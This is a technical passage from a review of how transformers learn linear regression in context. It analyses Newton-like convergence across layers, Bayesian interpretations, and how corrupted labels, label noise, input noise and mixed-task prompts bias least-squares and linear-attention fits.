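If d = 2, N = 40 and the variances are 1 and 0.1, the layer's factors are 0.95 and 0.77. Ridge regression with the best penalty would have a factor of roughly Nλ/(Nλ + σ²/τ²), so on average the layer behaves like ridge regression with a penalty that is too large by λ + tr Λ. This excess matters most when the labels are exact. It hardly matters when they are very noisy, because σ²/τ² is then much larger.

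The main positive result in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* is that the trained layer nearly matches the best possible predictor. The theorem assumes that τ² tr Λ, the average squared size of the clean label, is at most of the same order as the noise variance, and that the test prompt is about as long as the training prompts. If the test prompt length n is well below the training prompt length N, and the input variances fall off as 1/i² over directions i = 1, 2, 3, …, the layer's excess error is larger than that of ridge regression by a factor of order √(N/n).

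### How the layers in between improve the fit

A 12-layer transformer reaches the least-squares solution. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that taking one gradient step per layer, the early explanation, is too slow to account for what trained models do.

They trained a transformer as Garg and colleagues had, froze it, and fitted a new linear readout to the output of each layer, which gives one set of predictions per layer. They then looked for the number of steps of a known algorithm whose errors best matched the errors at that layer. One of the algorithms was an iterative form of Newton's method, which builds up the inverse of S = XᵀX (this time without dividing by the number of demonstrations) using only multiplication and subtraction:

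M_new = 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy.

In the running example, S is 14 and Xᵀy is 28. Starting from M = 0.05, the slope estimates are 1.4, 1.82, 1.984 and 1.9999. Each iteration squares the relative error, which falls from 0.3 to 0.09, then 0.008, then 0.00007. Gradient descent only multiplies the error by a constant at each step.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer advanced by roughly three Newton iterations, and the last few layers had essentially reached OLS. Gradient descent could also match each layer, but the number of steps needed grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers advanced by hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues also tested harder data, with input variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. They chose new directions for every prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could help. Matching the transformer then took gradient descent about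 2,000 steps, while Newton's method still took about 21 iterations, the same as before.

There is good evidence that trained transformers don't use plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence that they use Newton's method specifically. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, matches the layers just as steadily, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. That would allow only four iterations in 12 layers, so a trained 12-layer network that keeps pace with 21 iterations must be using a more efficient scheme. GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs, converges at the same fast rate as Newton's method, so the gradient-descent and Newton camps disagree partly over terminology.

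For corrupted prompts, it matters little whether a model resembles GD++ or Newton's method. The matrix M depends only on the inputs, so Newton's method, like GD++, can't give a label less weight when it is inconsistent with the others.

### Best guesses under the pretraining distribution

With Gaussian weight vectors and exact labels, OLS is also the prediction with the lowest expected error. On clean prompts we therefore can't tell a model that learned least squares from one that learned the Bayes-optimal prediction for its pretraining distribution. The Bayes-optimal prediction is the average of w·x_query over all the weight vectors that could occur in pretraining, weighted by their probability given the prompt.

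Label noise distinguishes least squares from ridge regression. Akyürek and colleagues trained models with different noise variances σ² and prior variances τ², then found the ridge penalty that best reproduced each model's predictions. In every case it was σ²/τ², the Bayes-optimal penalty for that model's training data. Garg and colleagues trained their model without noise, and it did not shrink its fits.

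The candidate estimators differ more under a less standard prior. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained transformers on regression problems with 10-dimensional weight vectors. The first entry of each vector was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine were standard Gaussian. The Bayes-optimal predictor computes the best fit for each of these two groups of vectors, then averages the two fits, weighting each by how well its group explains the prompt.

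For example, suppose the only demonstration is x = (1, 1, …, 1) with y = 3. If the first weight is 3, the other nine must sum to 0. If it is −3, they must sum to 6, which is less likely by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The two cases have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the best estimate of the first weight is about 2.3. Least squares spreads the label evenly over all ten weights and gives 0.3.

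The trained transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and its effective predictor was nearly identical to the Bayes-optimal weight vector at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues conclude that the model does not need to recognise the group before solving the task, since the weighted average does both at once.

An earlier result from Garg and colleagues fits the same explanation. They trained a model on problems whose weight vectors had only 3 nonzero entries out of 20, and its error was 0.58 with 5 demonstrations and 0.09 with 10. The Lasso, a standard method for sparse problems, had errors of 0.62 and 0.08, while shortest-vector least squares would give errors of about 0.75 and 0.5.

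The Bayesian reading and the second-order reading are compatible, because the first describes the answer that a deep model reaches and the second describes how fast its layers approach it. Both lead to OLS in the setting that Fu and colleagues mainly studied, with Gaussian weights and exact labels. They would lead to different answers on sparse weights or on the two-group prior, where Newton's method on the squared error would still converge to OLS rather than to the Bayesian answer.

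The Bayesian reading also has limits. It describes large models, but small ones perform worse than it predicts. Panwar and colleagues also found that models trained on a diverse enough mixture can handle families of functions outside that mixture, to which a strict Bayesian predictor would assign zero probability. In some runs, a model generalised to a wide set of tasks early in training and later lost the ability. The evidence for both readings is average agreement over random prompts, so transformers may still behave differently on unusual ones. Anwar and colleagues found such differences when attacks designed against least squares transferred poorly to transformers.

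### How many training tasks, and which ones

If a model's estimator reflects its pretraining distribution, the number of different weight vectors in training should matter. In the one-layer case, W has d² entries to learn. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* bounds the excess error after training on T prompts, each with its own w. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the bound is of order d²/T, up to logarithms. When a few directions hold most of the variance, far fewer prompts are enough, and the total dimension hardly matters. In the paper's experiments with one layer and with a three-layer transformer in 20 dimensions, the error approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grew.

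If training repeats the same weight vectors, the model can store them. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey et al., 2024) solves this case for one linear attention layer in the limit of high dimension d, where the prompt length and the number K of distinct weight vectors both grow in proportion to d. The layer's behaviour changes at K = d. When K is well below d, its error is close to that of a predictor that assumes w is one of the K training vectors and averages them according to how well each fits the prompt. When K is above d, the layer handles weight vectors that were not in its training data about as well as ridge regression does.

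When prompts are long and training data plentiful, the excess error on new tasks is proportional to 1 − K/d below the threshold and zero above it. This is because K random vectors span K of the d directions, so a new weight vector has on average a fraction 1 − K/d of its squared length outside that span. Training gave the layer only sampling noise outside the span, and suppressing that noise is the best it can do.

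Lu and colleagues also saw the transition near K = 20 in two-layer transformers with softmax attention, trained in 20 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model needed far more distinct weight vectors, about 1,000 for non-trivial performance and about 10,000 to match training on unlimited vectors. This is probably because a larger model can store more vectors before learning a general method becomes worthwhile, though the training setups also differ.

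The threshold complicates the Bayesian interpretation because the prior could be either the K vectors the model saw in training or the distribution they came from. If the prior is the K vectors, the memorising predictor is Bayes-optimal and ridge regression is not. Models trained with K above the threshold behave as if they had learned the wider distribution. Their match with the predictor that is Bayes-optimal for that distribution therefore depends on generalising beyond the K vectors, which doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone.

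Lu and colleagues also found that with a fixed set of training prompts and little or no regularisation, the error on new tasks peaks when the number of prompts is about d², the number of entries in W. They expect this peak to disappear when training keeps drawing fresh data, as language model training mostly does.

Related weight vectors have a similar effect even when there are many of them. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, drew all the training weight vectors from a subspace of r dimensions. For long prompts and plentiful training data, the trained layer's main term averages the yᵢxᵢ and projects the average onto that subspace, although the training loss has no explicit term for the projection. The projection reduces the error on tasks from the subspace, because any part of the average outside the subspace is scatter.

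The projection makes the estimate worse on an unrelated task. If r = 5 and d = 20, a random weight vector loses three quarters of its squared length on average. Label noise in pretraining also leaves two noise terms. One depends on how much the task resembles the training tasks and is smallest for tasks seen in pretraining. The other acts only on the part of the estimate outside the subspace and grows with the square root of the training prompts' length, so longer training prompts can make the layer worse on unfamiliar tasks. Takanami and colleagues derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but simulations in 60 dimensions agreed closely.

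In this setting, the estimator would mostly remove errors that corruption causes outside the subspace, but leave errors inside it unchanged. A corrupted demonstration may therefore affect the estimate more when the rule behind it resembles the training tasks.

### Longer training prompts can change the kind of step

The length of the training prompts affects the preconditioner as well as the amount of shrinkage. Josef Ott's thesis *Context Collapse* studies linear transformers that use the same weights in every layer, so every gradient step has the same preconditioner. With two layers and two input dimensions, the best preconditioner is diagonal when training prompts have fewer than 15 demonstrations. With 15 or more, it gains a skew-symmetric part (a matrix K with Kᵀ = −K), which turns the gradient as well as rescaling it.

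A small calculation suggests why adding a rotation to the preconditioner can help. Suppose the inputs in one prompt have variance 1 + e in one direction and 1 − e in the other. A gradient step with the identity as preconditioner multiplies the error by −e in the first direction and e in the second, so two identical steps multiply it by e² in both, which is 0.09 when e = 0.3. If we add a rotation of size b to the preconditioner, two steps multiply the error by e² − b²(1 − e²) instead, which is about 0.008 when b is also 0.3. Layers with separate weights can get a similar effect by using two different step sizes, but layers that share weights cannot.

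Ott fitted a formula to numerical results for other sizes, where L is the number of layers:

N_crit = 6.95 + 0.45d + 12.67 · d^1.44/L^2.43.

For two layers and d = 20, the fit gives about 190 demonstrations, if it holds that far. The result applies only to looped linear models, and nobody has shown that ordinary transformers do the same. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model trained on longer prompts runs the same algorithm with better-tuned constants.

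### Outside the training range

Garg and colleagues described their model as quite robust to prompts unlike those in training, and on several tests it was. When all the demonstration inputs had the same pattern of signs and the query usually had a different one, the error with 40 demonstrations was 0.004. It was 0.028 when the weight vectors were tripled, but 0.58 when the inputs were tripled. OLS would have been exact in all of these cases.

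Later work makes this weakness look more serious. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on noise-free polynomials of a single input, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They then widened the range of the coefficients but not the inputs. The results for straight lines, y = ax + b, are below. The third column divides the error by the average squared label, which grows with the coefficient range.

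| Coefficients between | Transformer's squared error | Share of average squared label | Ridge regression with a polynomial kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% | 0.00002 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.00009 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.62 | 16% | 0.0002 |
| −5 and 5 | 4.29 | 39% | 0.0007 |
| −10 and 10 | 27.06 | 61% | 0.0023 |

OLS is exact in every row. If the transformer were running least squares, or any algorithm whose predictions scale with the labels, the third column would be constant.

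Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two parts of the architecture, the final normalisation and attention. Standard transformers normalise the final vector before reading the prediction from it. This bounds the vector's length, so the prediction cannot exceed a fixed size, however large the labels in the prompt are. A model they trained without the final normalisation worked well inside the training range but still failed outside it. Under these shifts, attention can also concentrate on a few demonstrations and lose the information in the rest. Longer training, a wider training range and rescaling each prompt by the size of its labels all changed the size of the errors but did not remove the pattern.

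Least squares therefore describes a deep transformer's predictions well only on prompts that resemble its training data. A single corrupted label of −30 among labels smaller than 10 in magnitude can be enough to make a prompt too different from that data.

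## How do corrupted demonstrations shift the fitted predictor?

A label far outside the training range can make a transformer behave unpredictably. But many corrupted labels are of ordinary size, and a deep transformer may still give roughly the least-squares answer to a prompt that contains them. If it does, we can calculate how they shift the fit.

### The least-squares fit to two rules

Suppose the clean demonstrations follow y = w·x and the corrupted ones follow y = v·x, without noise. Let S be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all demonstrations, and S_C the same sum over the corrupted ones only. Each corrupted label equals the clean label plus (v − w)·xᵢ, so

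Xᵀy = Sw + S_C(v − w).

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives the OLS fit:

w_OLS = w + S⁻¹S_C(v − w).

This is exact whenever S is invertible. The matrix S⁻¹S_C is the corrupted pairs' share of the total variation in the inputs. In one dimension, it is Σx² over the corrupted pairs divided by Σx² over all pairs. If (2, 4) in the running example becomes (2, −2), then v = −1, the share is 4/14, and the fitted slope is 2 + (4/14)(−3) ≈ 1.14.

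To find the average fit, suppose that all inputs come from the same distribution and that chance decides which pairs are corrupted. The matrices S⁻¹xᵢxᵢᵀ then have the same mean for every i. They add up to S⁻¹S, which is the identity matrix, so each has mean I/n. The εn corrupted pairs together contribute εI, and therefore

E[w_OLS] = (1 − ε)w + εv.

For Gaussian inputs this holds for every prompt with more than d demonstrations, whatever their covariance.

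In the running example, flipping the sign of one label gives a fitted slope of 1.71 if the label belongs to (1, 2), 0.86 if it belongs to (2, 4), and −0.57 if it belongs to (3, 6). These slopes average 0.67, which is (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·(−2).

The symmetry argument for least squares also applies to ridge regression, a fixed number of gradient steps, Newton's method and a GD++ network of any depth, because they all predict with a weighted sum of the labels, where the weights depend only on the inputs. Their average fit to a corrupted prompt is the same as their average fit to a clean prompt whose true rule is (1 − ε)w + εv.

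### More demonstrations reduce the scatter but not the bias

The average fit differs from the clean rule by ε(v − w), which does not depend on the number of demonstrations n. If a quarter of the labels have the wrong sign, then ε = 1/4 and v = −w, so the average fit is 0.5w with either 40 or 40,000 demonstrations.

The scatter around that average does shrink. Write w̄ for (1 − ε)w + εv. Relative to w̄, a clean label is off by −ε(v − w)·x and a corrupted label by (1 − ε)(v − w)·x. These deviations have mean zero and, for inputs with unit variance, an average square of ε(1 − ε)‖v − w‖². They scatter the fit almost exactly as label noise of that variance would, by

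ε(1 − ε)‖v − w‖² · d/(n − d − 1).

Setting this equal to the squared bias, ε²‖v − w‖², gives the prompt length at which bias takes over:

n = d + 1 + d(1 − ε)/ε.

The threshold prompt length does not depend on v. In 20 dimensions it is about 81 demonstrations for ε = 0.25 and about 201 for ε = 0.1. Adding demonstrations with the same share of corruption still helps considerably below that length, but barely helps well above it.

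The bias comes from least squares rather than from the data. Suppose there are 40 pairs in 20 dimensions, 30 of them exact and 10 corrupted. The clean rule w fits 30 pairs perfectly, and with random inputs no other weight vector fits more than 20. A search through subsets of the pairs would therefore recover w exactly. Least squares does not recover w because it cannot give less weight to pairs that disagree with the others.

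Methods that reduce the weight of such pairs can also leave the fit biased. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) compares several estimators on 200 simulated regression problems with clustered outliers. Least squares substantially underestimated the slope. Huber regression and Tukey's biweight, two standard methods that limit the influence of pairs with large errors, reduced the bias without removing it, and their estimates varied widely between simulations. A fourth method matched the distribution of the data as a whole instead of minimising squared errors. It was less sensitive to outliers but still fitted the contaminated mixture, so its shift persists even with unlimited data if the share of contamination stays fixed.

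### One trained attention layer has two biases

Everything so far is textbook least squares. For transformers, the firmest published result concerns a single linear attention layer trained on exact labels. With inputs of unit variance, its effective predictor is c times the average of yᵢxᵢ, where c = N/(N + d + 1). For a prompt with two rules, the mean is

c[(1 − ε)w + εv].

With N = 40, d = 20, ε = 0.25 and v = −w, this is 0.328w, compared with 0.5w for OLS. The gap from the clean rule splits into two parts:

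(1 − c)w + cε(w − v).

In this example, the layer's bias is the sum of 0.344w from the shrinkage it applies to clean prompts and 0.328w from corruption. The corruption bias is only two thirds that of OLS because the layer shrinks the corrupted labels along with the clean ones.

For this case, the table gives the expected squared error on a clean query, as a multiple of ‖w‖², when exactly a quarter of the demonstrations are corrupted.

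| Demonstrations | OLS: squared bias | OLS: scatter | OLS: total | One layer: squared bias | One layer: scatter | One layer: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.45 |

With 40 demonstrations, OLS does slightly worse than a model that always answers zero, whose error is 1. The single layer does better than OLS because its shrinkage limits the scatter. With 400 demonstrations, OLS does better than the single layer.

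Shrinkage and corruption bias add up when v points away from w, but they can also cancel. If v = 3w, the mixture averages 1.5w and the layer returns 0.98w, almost exactly the clean rule. The match is a coincidence, because shrinkage does not change the proportion of v to w in the fit.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result that covers this mixture. If the demonstrations are independent draws from any distribution of pairs with the right input covariance, the layer approaches the best linear predictor for that distribution as N and n grow. For two rules that share an input distribution, that predictor is (1 − ε)w + εv. They conclude that the trained layer easily tolerates a change of task, but they measure error on a query whose label comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so it can be corrupted too. In the sign-flip example, 0.5w has an average squared error of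 0.75‖w‖² against such labels, the lowest of any linear predictor. Against the clean rule, its error is 0.25‖w‖², whereas w would have none.

There is no such theorem for deep transformers. They behave much like least squares on clean prompts, which suggests a mean near (1 − ε)w + εv, but standard pretraining never includes a prompt with two rules, so the match may not hold on corrupted prompts.

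### Large inputs count for more

The formula (1 − ε)w + εv assumes that clean and corrupted inputs come from the same distribution. If the corrupted inputs are k times as large, each corrupted pair adds k² times as much to the sum of squares, and in a long prompt the fit approaches

[(1 − ε)w + εk²v] / (1 − ε + εk²).

If one pair in ten is corrupted (ε = 0.1) and the corrupted inputs are three times the normal size (k = 3), the clean pairs and the corrupted pairs each have a total weight of 0.9, so the fit lands halfway between the clean predictor w and the corrupted predictor v. At normal size, half the pairs would have to be corrupted to shift the fit that far. If the corrupted inputs are instead a third of the normal size, their weight falls to about 1%.

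In several dimensions, the extra pull acts only in the directions where the corrupted inputs are larger than normal. Suppose one pair in ten is corrupted, and the corrupted inputs are three times the normal size along the first axis but normal along the second. The fit then moves halfway toward v in its first coordinate and a tenth of the way in its second.

Statisticians know this weighting well. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) proves that, in a related regression model whose slope differs across the population, the estimate converges to an average of the slopes, weighted by how much the regressors vary in each part of the population. Economists meet the same problem when they pool data on many individuals and a small group has a different slope. According to *Detection Boundaries for Panel Slope Homogeneity Tests Under Small-Group Heterogeneity* (2025), if the group's inputs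 have the same second moments (average squares and products) as the whole sample, the pooled estimate can still be valid for the average slope while being invalid for the majority's slope. This can happen even when a test finds no difference between the slopes.

For a single pair, the exact effect is simple. An error of η in the i-th label moves the OLS prediction for the query by

η · x_queryᵀS⁻¹xᵢ.

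The error shifts the prediction most when xᵢ is large and points the same way as the query, after S⁻¹ adjusts for how much the inputs vary in each direction. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) estimate how much each training point moves a prediction by multiplying the same quantity, which they call input alignment, by the point's residual (the difference between its label and the fit).

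Setting the query equal to xᵢ gives the pair's leverage, xᵢᵀS⁻¹xᵢ. Because the pairs in the running example differ in leverage, flipping the label of (3, 6) changes the sign of the slope, while flipping that of (1, 2) lowers it by only 0.29. Leverages sum to d, so their average is d/n. With 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the average is one half, so a typical label error moves the fit at its own input by half the size of the error. An adversary who can choose the inputs can make the leverage much higher.

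Linear attention has no S⁻¹ to adjust for large inputs, so making the corrupted inputs three times as large raises the weight on v ninefold and leaves the weight on w unchanged. If a tenth of the pairs are corrupted and have inputs this large, the mean of the trained layer is c(0.9w + 0.9v), or 0.59w + 0.59v for N = 40 and d = 20. In a least-squares fit, by contrast, the weights on w and v add up to one, so raising the weight on v lowers the weight on w.

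### Noise, offsets and errors in the inputs

The remaining kinds of corruption follow from one textbook formula. If every label is y = w·x + e, where x is the input as it appears in the prompt, the OLS fit to a long prompt approaches

w + E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xe].

The bias depends only on E[xe], the average product of the input and the error.

Zero-mean label noise that is independent of the inputs does not bias OLS, because E[xe] = 0. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) derive the exact test error for one linear attention layer in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*. With inputs of unit variance, noise of variance σ² adds σ²c²d/n to the error, a term that vanishes as the prompt grows. For σ² = 1, N = n = 40 and d = 20, this term is 0.21, whereas the same noise gives OLS an error of 1.05.

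Shi and colleagues also limit the rank of the layer's attention matrix as a stand-in for model size. The best matrix of rank r keeps only the r directions in which the inputs vary most, so the noise term grows with r instead of d. A smaller model therefore picks up less noise but misses any part of w outside those directions. They use this to explain why larger language models are more affected by flipped labels, treating a higher share of flips as a larger σ². In regression, however, the two are not equivalent, because flipping a share p of the labels moves the average fit to (1 − 2p)w, while zero-mean noise of any size leaves it at w.

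If every label is shifted by a constant b, then E[xe] = bE[x]. This is zero when the inputs have mean zero, so OLS has no bias in the slope even without an intercept. In the running example the inputs average 2, and adding 1 to every label raises the slope from 2 to 34/14, or about 2.43. With inputs of −1, 0 and 1, the same offset would leave the slope at 2. In a short prompt, the sample average is usually not exactly zero even when the inputs' distribution has mean zero, so the offset still changes the fitted slope. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, an offset of 1 on every label adds the same variance to the OLS fit as label noise of variance 1.

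Noise in the inputs causes a bias even when every label is exact. Suppose the true inputs have unit variance in each direction, and a fraction ε of the prompt's inputs also carry noise of variance s². The average of x̃x̃ᵀ over the observed inputs x̃ rises to (1 + εs²)I, while the average of x̃y stays at w. The OLS fit therefore approaches

w/(1 + εs²).

Adding noise of variance s² = 4 to a quarter of the inputs gives a fit of 0.5w, the same as flipping the sign of a quarter of the labels. The noisy pairs act like a second rule with high leverage. Fitted alone, they would give a slope of w/(1 + s²) = 0.2w. Their observed inputs are larger on average than the clean ones, so they get a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.25 in the combined fit. The weighted average of the two slopes is 0.375w + 0.625·0.2w = 0.5w.

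The same bias appears when fitting a linear model of a dynamical system to noisy measurements of its state. In *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split the least-squares error into two terms. The first shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of measurements. The second never vanishes, because it contains a sum of squared measurement noise that grows as fast as the sum of squares it is divided by.

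A trained attention layer's mean, by contrast, stays at cw because noise in the inputs does not change the average of yᵢxᵢ, but its estimates scatter more. The table compares the two estimators, assuming that the true inputs have zero mean and unit variance.

| Corruption | OLS, long prompt | One trained linear attention layer, mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-mean label noise | w | cw |
| Constant offset | w | cw |
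| Fraction ε follows v | (1 − ε)w + εv | c[(1 − ε)w + εv] |
| Fraction ε follows v, inputs k times as large | [(1 − ε)w + εk²v]/(1 − ε + εk²) | c[(1 − ε)w + εk²v] |
| Noise of variance s² in a fraction ε of inputs | w/(1 + εs²) | cw |

The results in the OLS column are standard statistics, and those in the last column follow from the published formula for the trained layer. For input noise and for large inputs, the two columns differ by more than the factor c, so a transformer's depth should change how it responds to corruption in these cases. This difference would be useful for testing which estimator a trained model uses.

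### Prompts that hold several tasks

When a prompt contains examples of one task followed by examples of another, the first task's examples are corrupted demonstrations for a query about the second, even though they are correct for their own task. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analyses this case for one linear attention layer. The prompt contains T regression tasks in a row. Task s has its own weight vector w_s and M demonstrations, followed by a query. The layer was pretrained on prompts with one task each, so its weights are the ones Zhang and colleagues derived.

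In the first version of the layer, every token attends to the whole prompt, including later tasks. The layer divides its sum by M rather than by the total number of demonstrations, so it adds the tasks' contributions. For long prompts, its effective predictor is about w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T, so two tasks with the same rule w would produce 2w. Dividing by the total number of demonstrations would give the average instead.

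The second version uses a mask, as language models do, so that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The layer divides by the number of tokens so far, and for a query in task t the effective predictor is close to the average of w₁ to w_t. With inputs of unit variance and large N and M, the expected squared error is

(d + 1)M/(t²(M + 1)²) · Σ‖w_s‖² + ‖(1/t)Σw_s − w_t‖²,

where both sums run over tasks 1 to t. The first term is variance, which shrinks as M grows. The second is bias, and it is the mixture bias again. The earlier tasks supply a fraction ε = (t − 1)/t of the demonstrations, the average of their weight vectors plays the part of v, and the term equals ε²‖v − w_t‖².

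Earlier tasks can still help, because they provide more data. If an earlier task's weight vector has the same length as the current one and makes an angle θ with it, including that task halves the variance and adds a squared bias of sin²(θ/2)‖w‖². With 20 demonstrations per task in 20 dimensions, this lowers the total error up to an angle of nearly 90 degrees, so even an almost unrelated task does no harm. With 200 demonstrations per task, the limit is about 26 degrees. An earlier task has to be more similar when there are more demonstrations per task, because there is less variance left to remove.

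The layer's shrinkage depends on the length N of its pretraining prompts, so Li and colleagues can derive the N at which it exactly cancels the bias from other tasks in a given direction. In the earlier example with v = 3w, that N is 42, which is why the layer trained at N = 40 came so close to the clean rule. Cancellation is possible only when the other tasks inflate the fit, and choosing the right N in advance requires knowing those tasks.

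Li and colleagues also study forgetting, which they define as the change in the prediction for a task-t query between the end of task t and the end of the prompt. In the limit of long prompts, this is the change from an average over the first t tasks to an average over all T. For five unrelated tasks with weight vectors of length 1, the squared change is 1/t − 1/5, or 0.8 for the first task and 0.05 for the fourth. Earlier tasks were also forgotten more in their experiments with 12-layer transformers. In their formula, this happens because more tasks follow the earlier ones. They instead attribute it to attention weights that decay with distance, although the formula weights all the demonstrations equally. They also conclude that similar later tasks make forgetting worse, but the formula implies the opposite, since identical tasks leave the average unchanged.

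The experiments are consistent with the bias term in one respect. With five tasks of 20 demonstrations each, the 12-layer model's error rose as the angle between the tasks' weight vectors grew. The prompt length did not change, so the rise must come from the tasks becoming less similar.

The effect of prompt length is harder to interpret. For unrelated tasks, the formula gives an error that falls steadily as M grows and levels off at the bias, but the 12-layer model's error on later tasks peaked at intermediate lengths, such as M = 3. Li and colleagues count this as support for their theory, but least squares gives a simpler explanation. Its scatter peaks when the number of demonstrations is near d. Five tasks with three demonstrations each make 15 demonstrations, which is close to the 20 dimensions of Garg and colleagues' setup, which this study followed.

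On sparse regression tasks, errors also jumped sharply at longer lengths, which Li and colleagues again attribute to interference between tasks. The error, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, jumped between M = 7 and M = 9 for the fifth task, between 9 and 11 for the fourth, and between 11 and 13 for the third. The second task had no jump up to M = 19. If we count each query as a pair, every jump falls where the prompt first exceeds 40 pairs. Studies that follow Garg and colleagues typically train on prompts of about 40 pairs, so the model was probably failing on prompts longer than any it had seen in training.

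Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts with M examples of sentiment classification followed by M examples of news topic classification. With one example of each, accuracy on news topics was 58%, compared with 74% without the sentiment example. With 19 of each, it was 68%, compared with 67% without the sentiment examples. An averaging layer would have stayed biased, since half of the demonstrations still came from the other task. The language model apparently learned to separate the two tasks, perhaps because the prompt labelled each block with the task's name. It did not separate them when the final query was a sentiment question, and accuracy fell from 92% to 54% even with 19 examples of each task, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

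## How well do trained transformers cope with noisy labels?

Zero-mean label noise adds variance to a least-squares fit but no bias, and the ridge penalty that best controls this variance depends on the noise level. If every training prompt has the same noise level, the model can learn one fixed penalty, but if the level varies between prompts, the model has to estimate the level from the demonstrations.

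### What an unknown noise level costs

With 20 demonstrations in 10 dimensions, weights of variance 1 and noise of σ = 5, the best ridge penalty is 25. Ridge regression then has an expected squared error of about 6, compared with 28 for OLS and 10 for a model that always predicts zero. On a prompt with exact labels, the same penalty gives an error of about 4, while OLS has none, so no single penalty is best for both prompts.

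The usual estimate of the noise variance σ² is the sum of squared residuals from the OLS fit, divided by n − d. The pairs (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 5) have the same OLS slope as the running example, 2, but their residuals are 1, 1 and −1, so the estimate is 3/2. With 20 demonstrations in 10 dimensions, the estimate is typically off by about 45%. With 10 or fewer, it doesn't exist, because OLS fits every label exactly.

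The size of the labels is a cruder signal of noise. In the running example, the squared labels sum to 56 without noise and 59 with it. For inputs of unit variance, the average squared label is about ‖w‖² + σ², so in 10 dimensions noise of σ = 5 raises it from about 10 to about 35.

Because any estimate of the noise is uncertain, the Bayes-optimal prediction averages the ridge fits over all plausible noise levels instead of using one penalty. A network could therefore do better than ridge regression with an estimated penalty.

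### Networks trained on many noise levels

Vladymyrov and colleagues took up this problem from *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), which proves that a transformer can approximate ridge regression with a given penalty to any accuracy. That work's experiments used only two noise levels. Vladymyrov and colleagues drew a level for each prompt uniformly between 0 and a maximum, which they varied from 0 to 7, or picked it from the set {1, 3} or {1, 3, 5}. They trained linear transformers with one to seven layers on prompts of 20 demonstrations in 10 dimensions. They compared these networks with three versions of ridge regression:

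- one fixed penalty for all prompts, tuned to the mix of noise levels
- a penalty estimated from each prompt's residuals
- the same estimate with a cap and a multiplier, both tuned to the mix.

The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeds that of ridge regression with the true noise level. That ideal method's error is about 3 when σ varies from 0 to 5.

| Method | σ from 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 7 | σ is 1 or 3 |
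| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge, fixed penalty | 0.009 | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.530 | 0.222 |
| Ridge, estimated penalty | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Ridge, estimated and tuned | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 |
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.009 | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 |
| Linear transformer, 4 layers | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| Linear transformer, 7 layers | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.010 |

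GD++ does almost exactly as well as ridge regression with a fixed penalty. Its weights on the labels depend only on the inputs, so it can't adjust them to the amount of label noise in a prompt, and extra layers don't help. The unrestricted linear transformer keeps improving with depth, and at seven layers it beats the tuned ridge baseline when noise is high or comes from a small set of levels. The ridge baselines can invert matrices, but a linear transformer can't. An iterative version of the second baseline, which used gradient descent instead of matrix inversion, needed about 100 steps.

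The seven-layer network has a modest practical advantage over a fixed penalty. For σ between 0 and 5, the fixed penalty adds about 12% to the unavoidable error, and the network adds about 1.5%.

### How the networks respond to noise

Networks with diagonal weight matrices, which have only four learned parameters per layer, did nearly as well as unrestricted ones. GD++ uses two of the four, one for the gradient step and one for the change to the inputs. The other two let the size of the labels affect the fit.

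One of these numbers rescales every label slot, including the query's, by the factor 1 + c·Σyᵢ². If c is negative, the fit shrinks more on noisy prompts. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to shrink the fit by the ideal amount when there are only two noise levels and unlimited demonstrations. In their setting, the ideal multiplier on the OLS fit is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 0.1 for σ = 3. The first layer takes a gradient step, and the second multiplies the result by a linear function of σ², which it computes from the size of the labels. The function 0.55 − 0.05σ² gives both ideal values.

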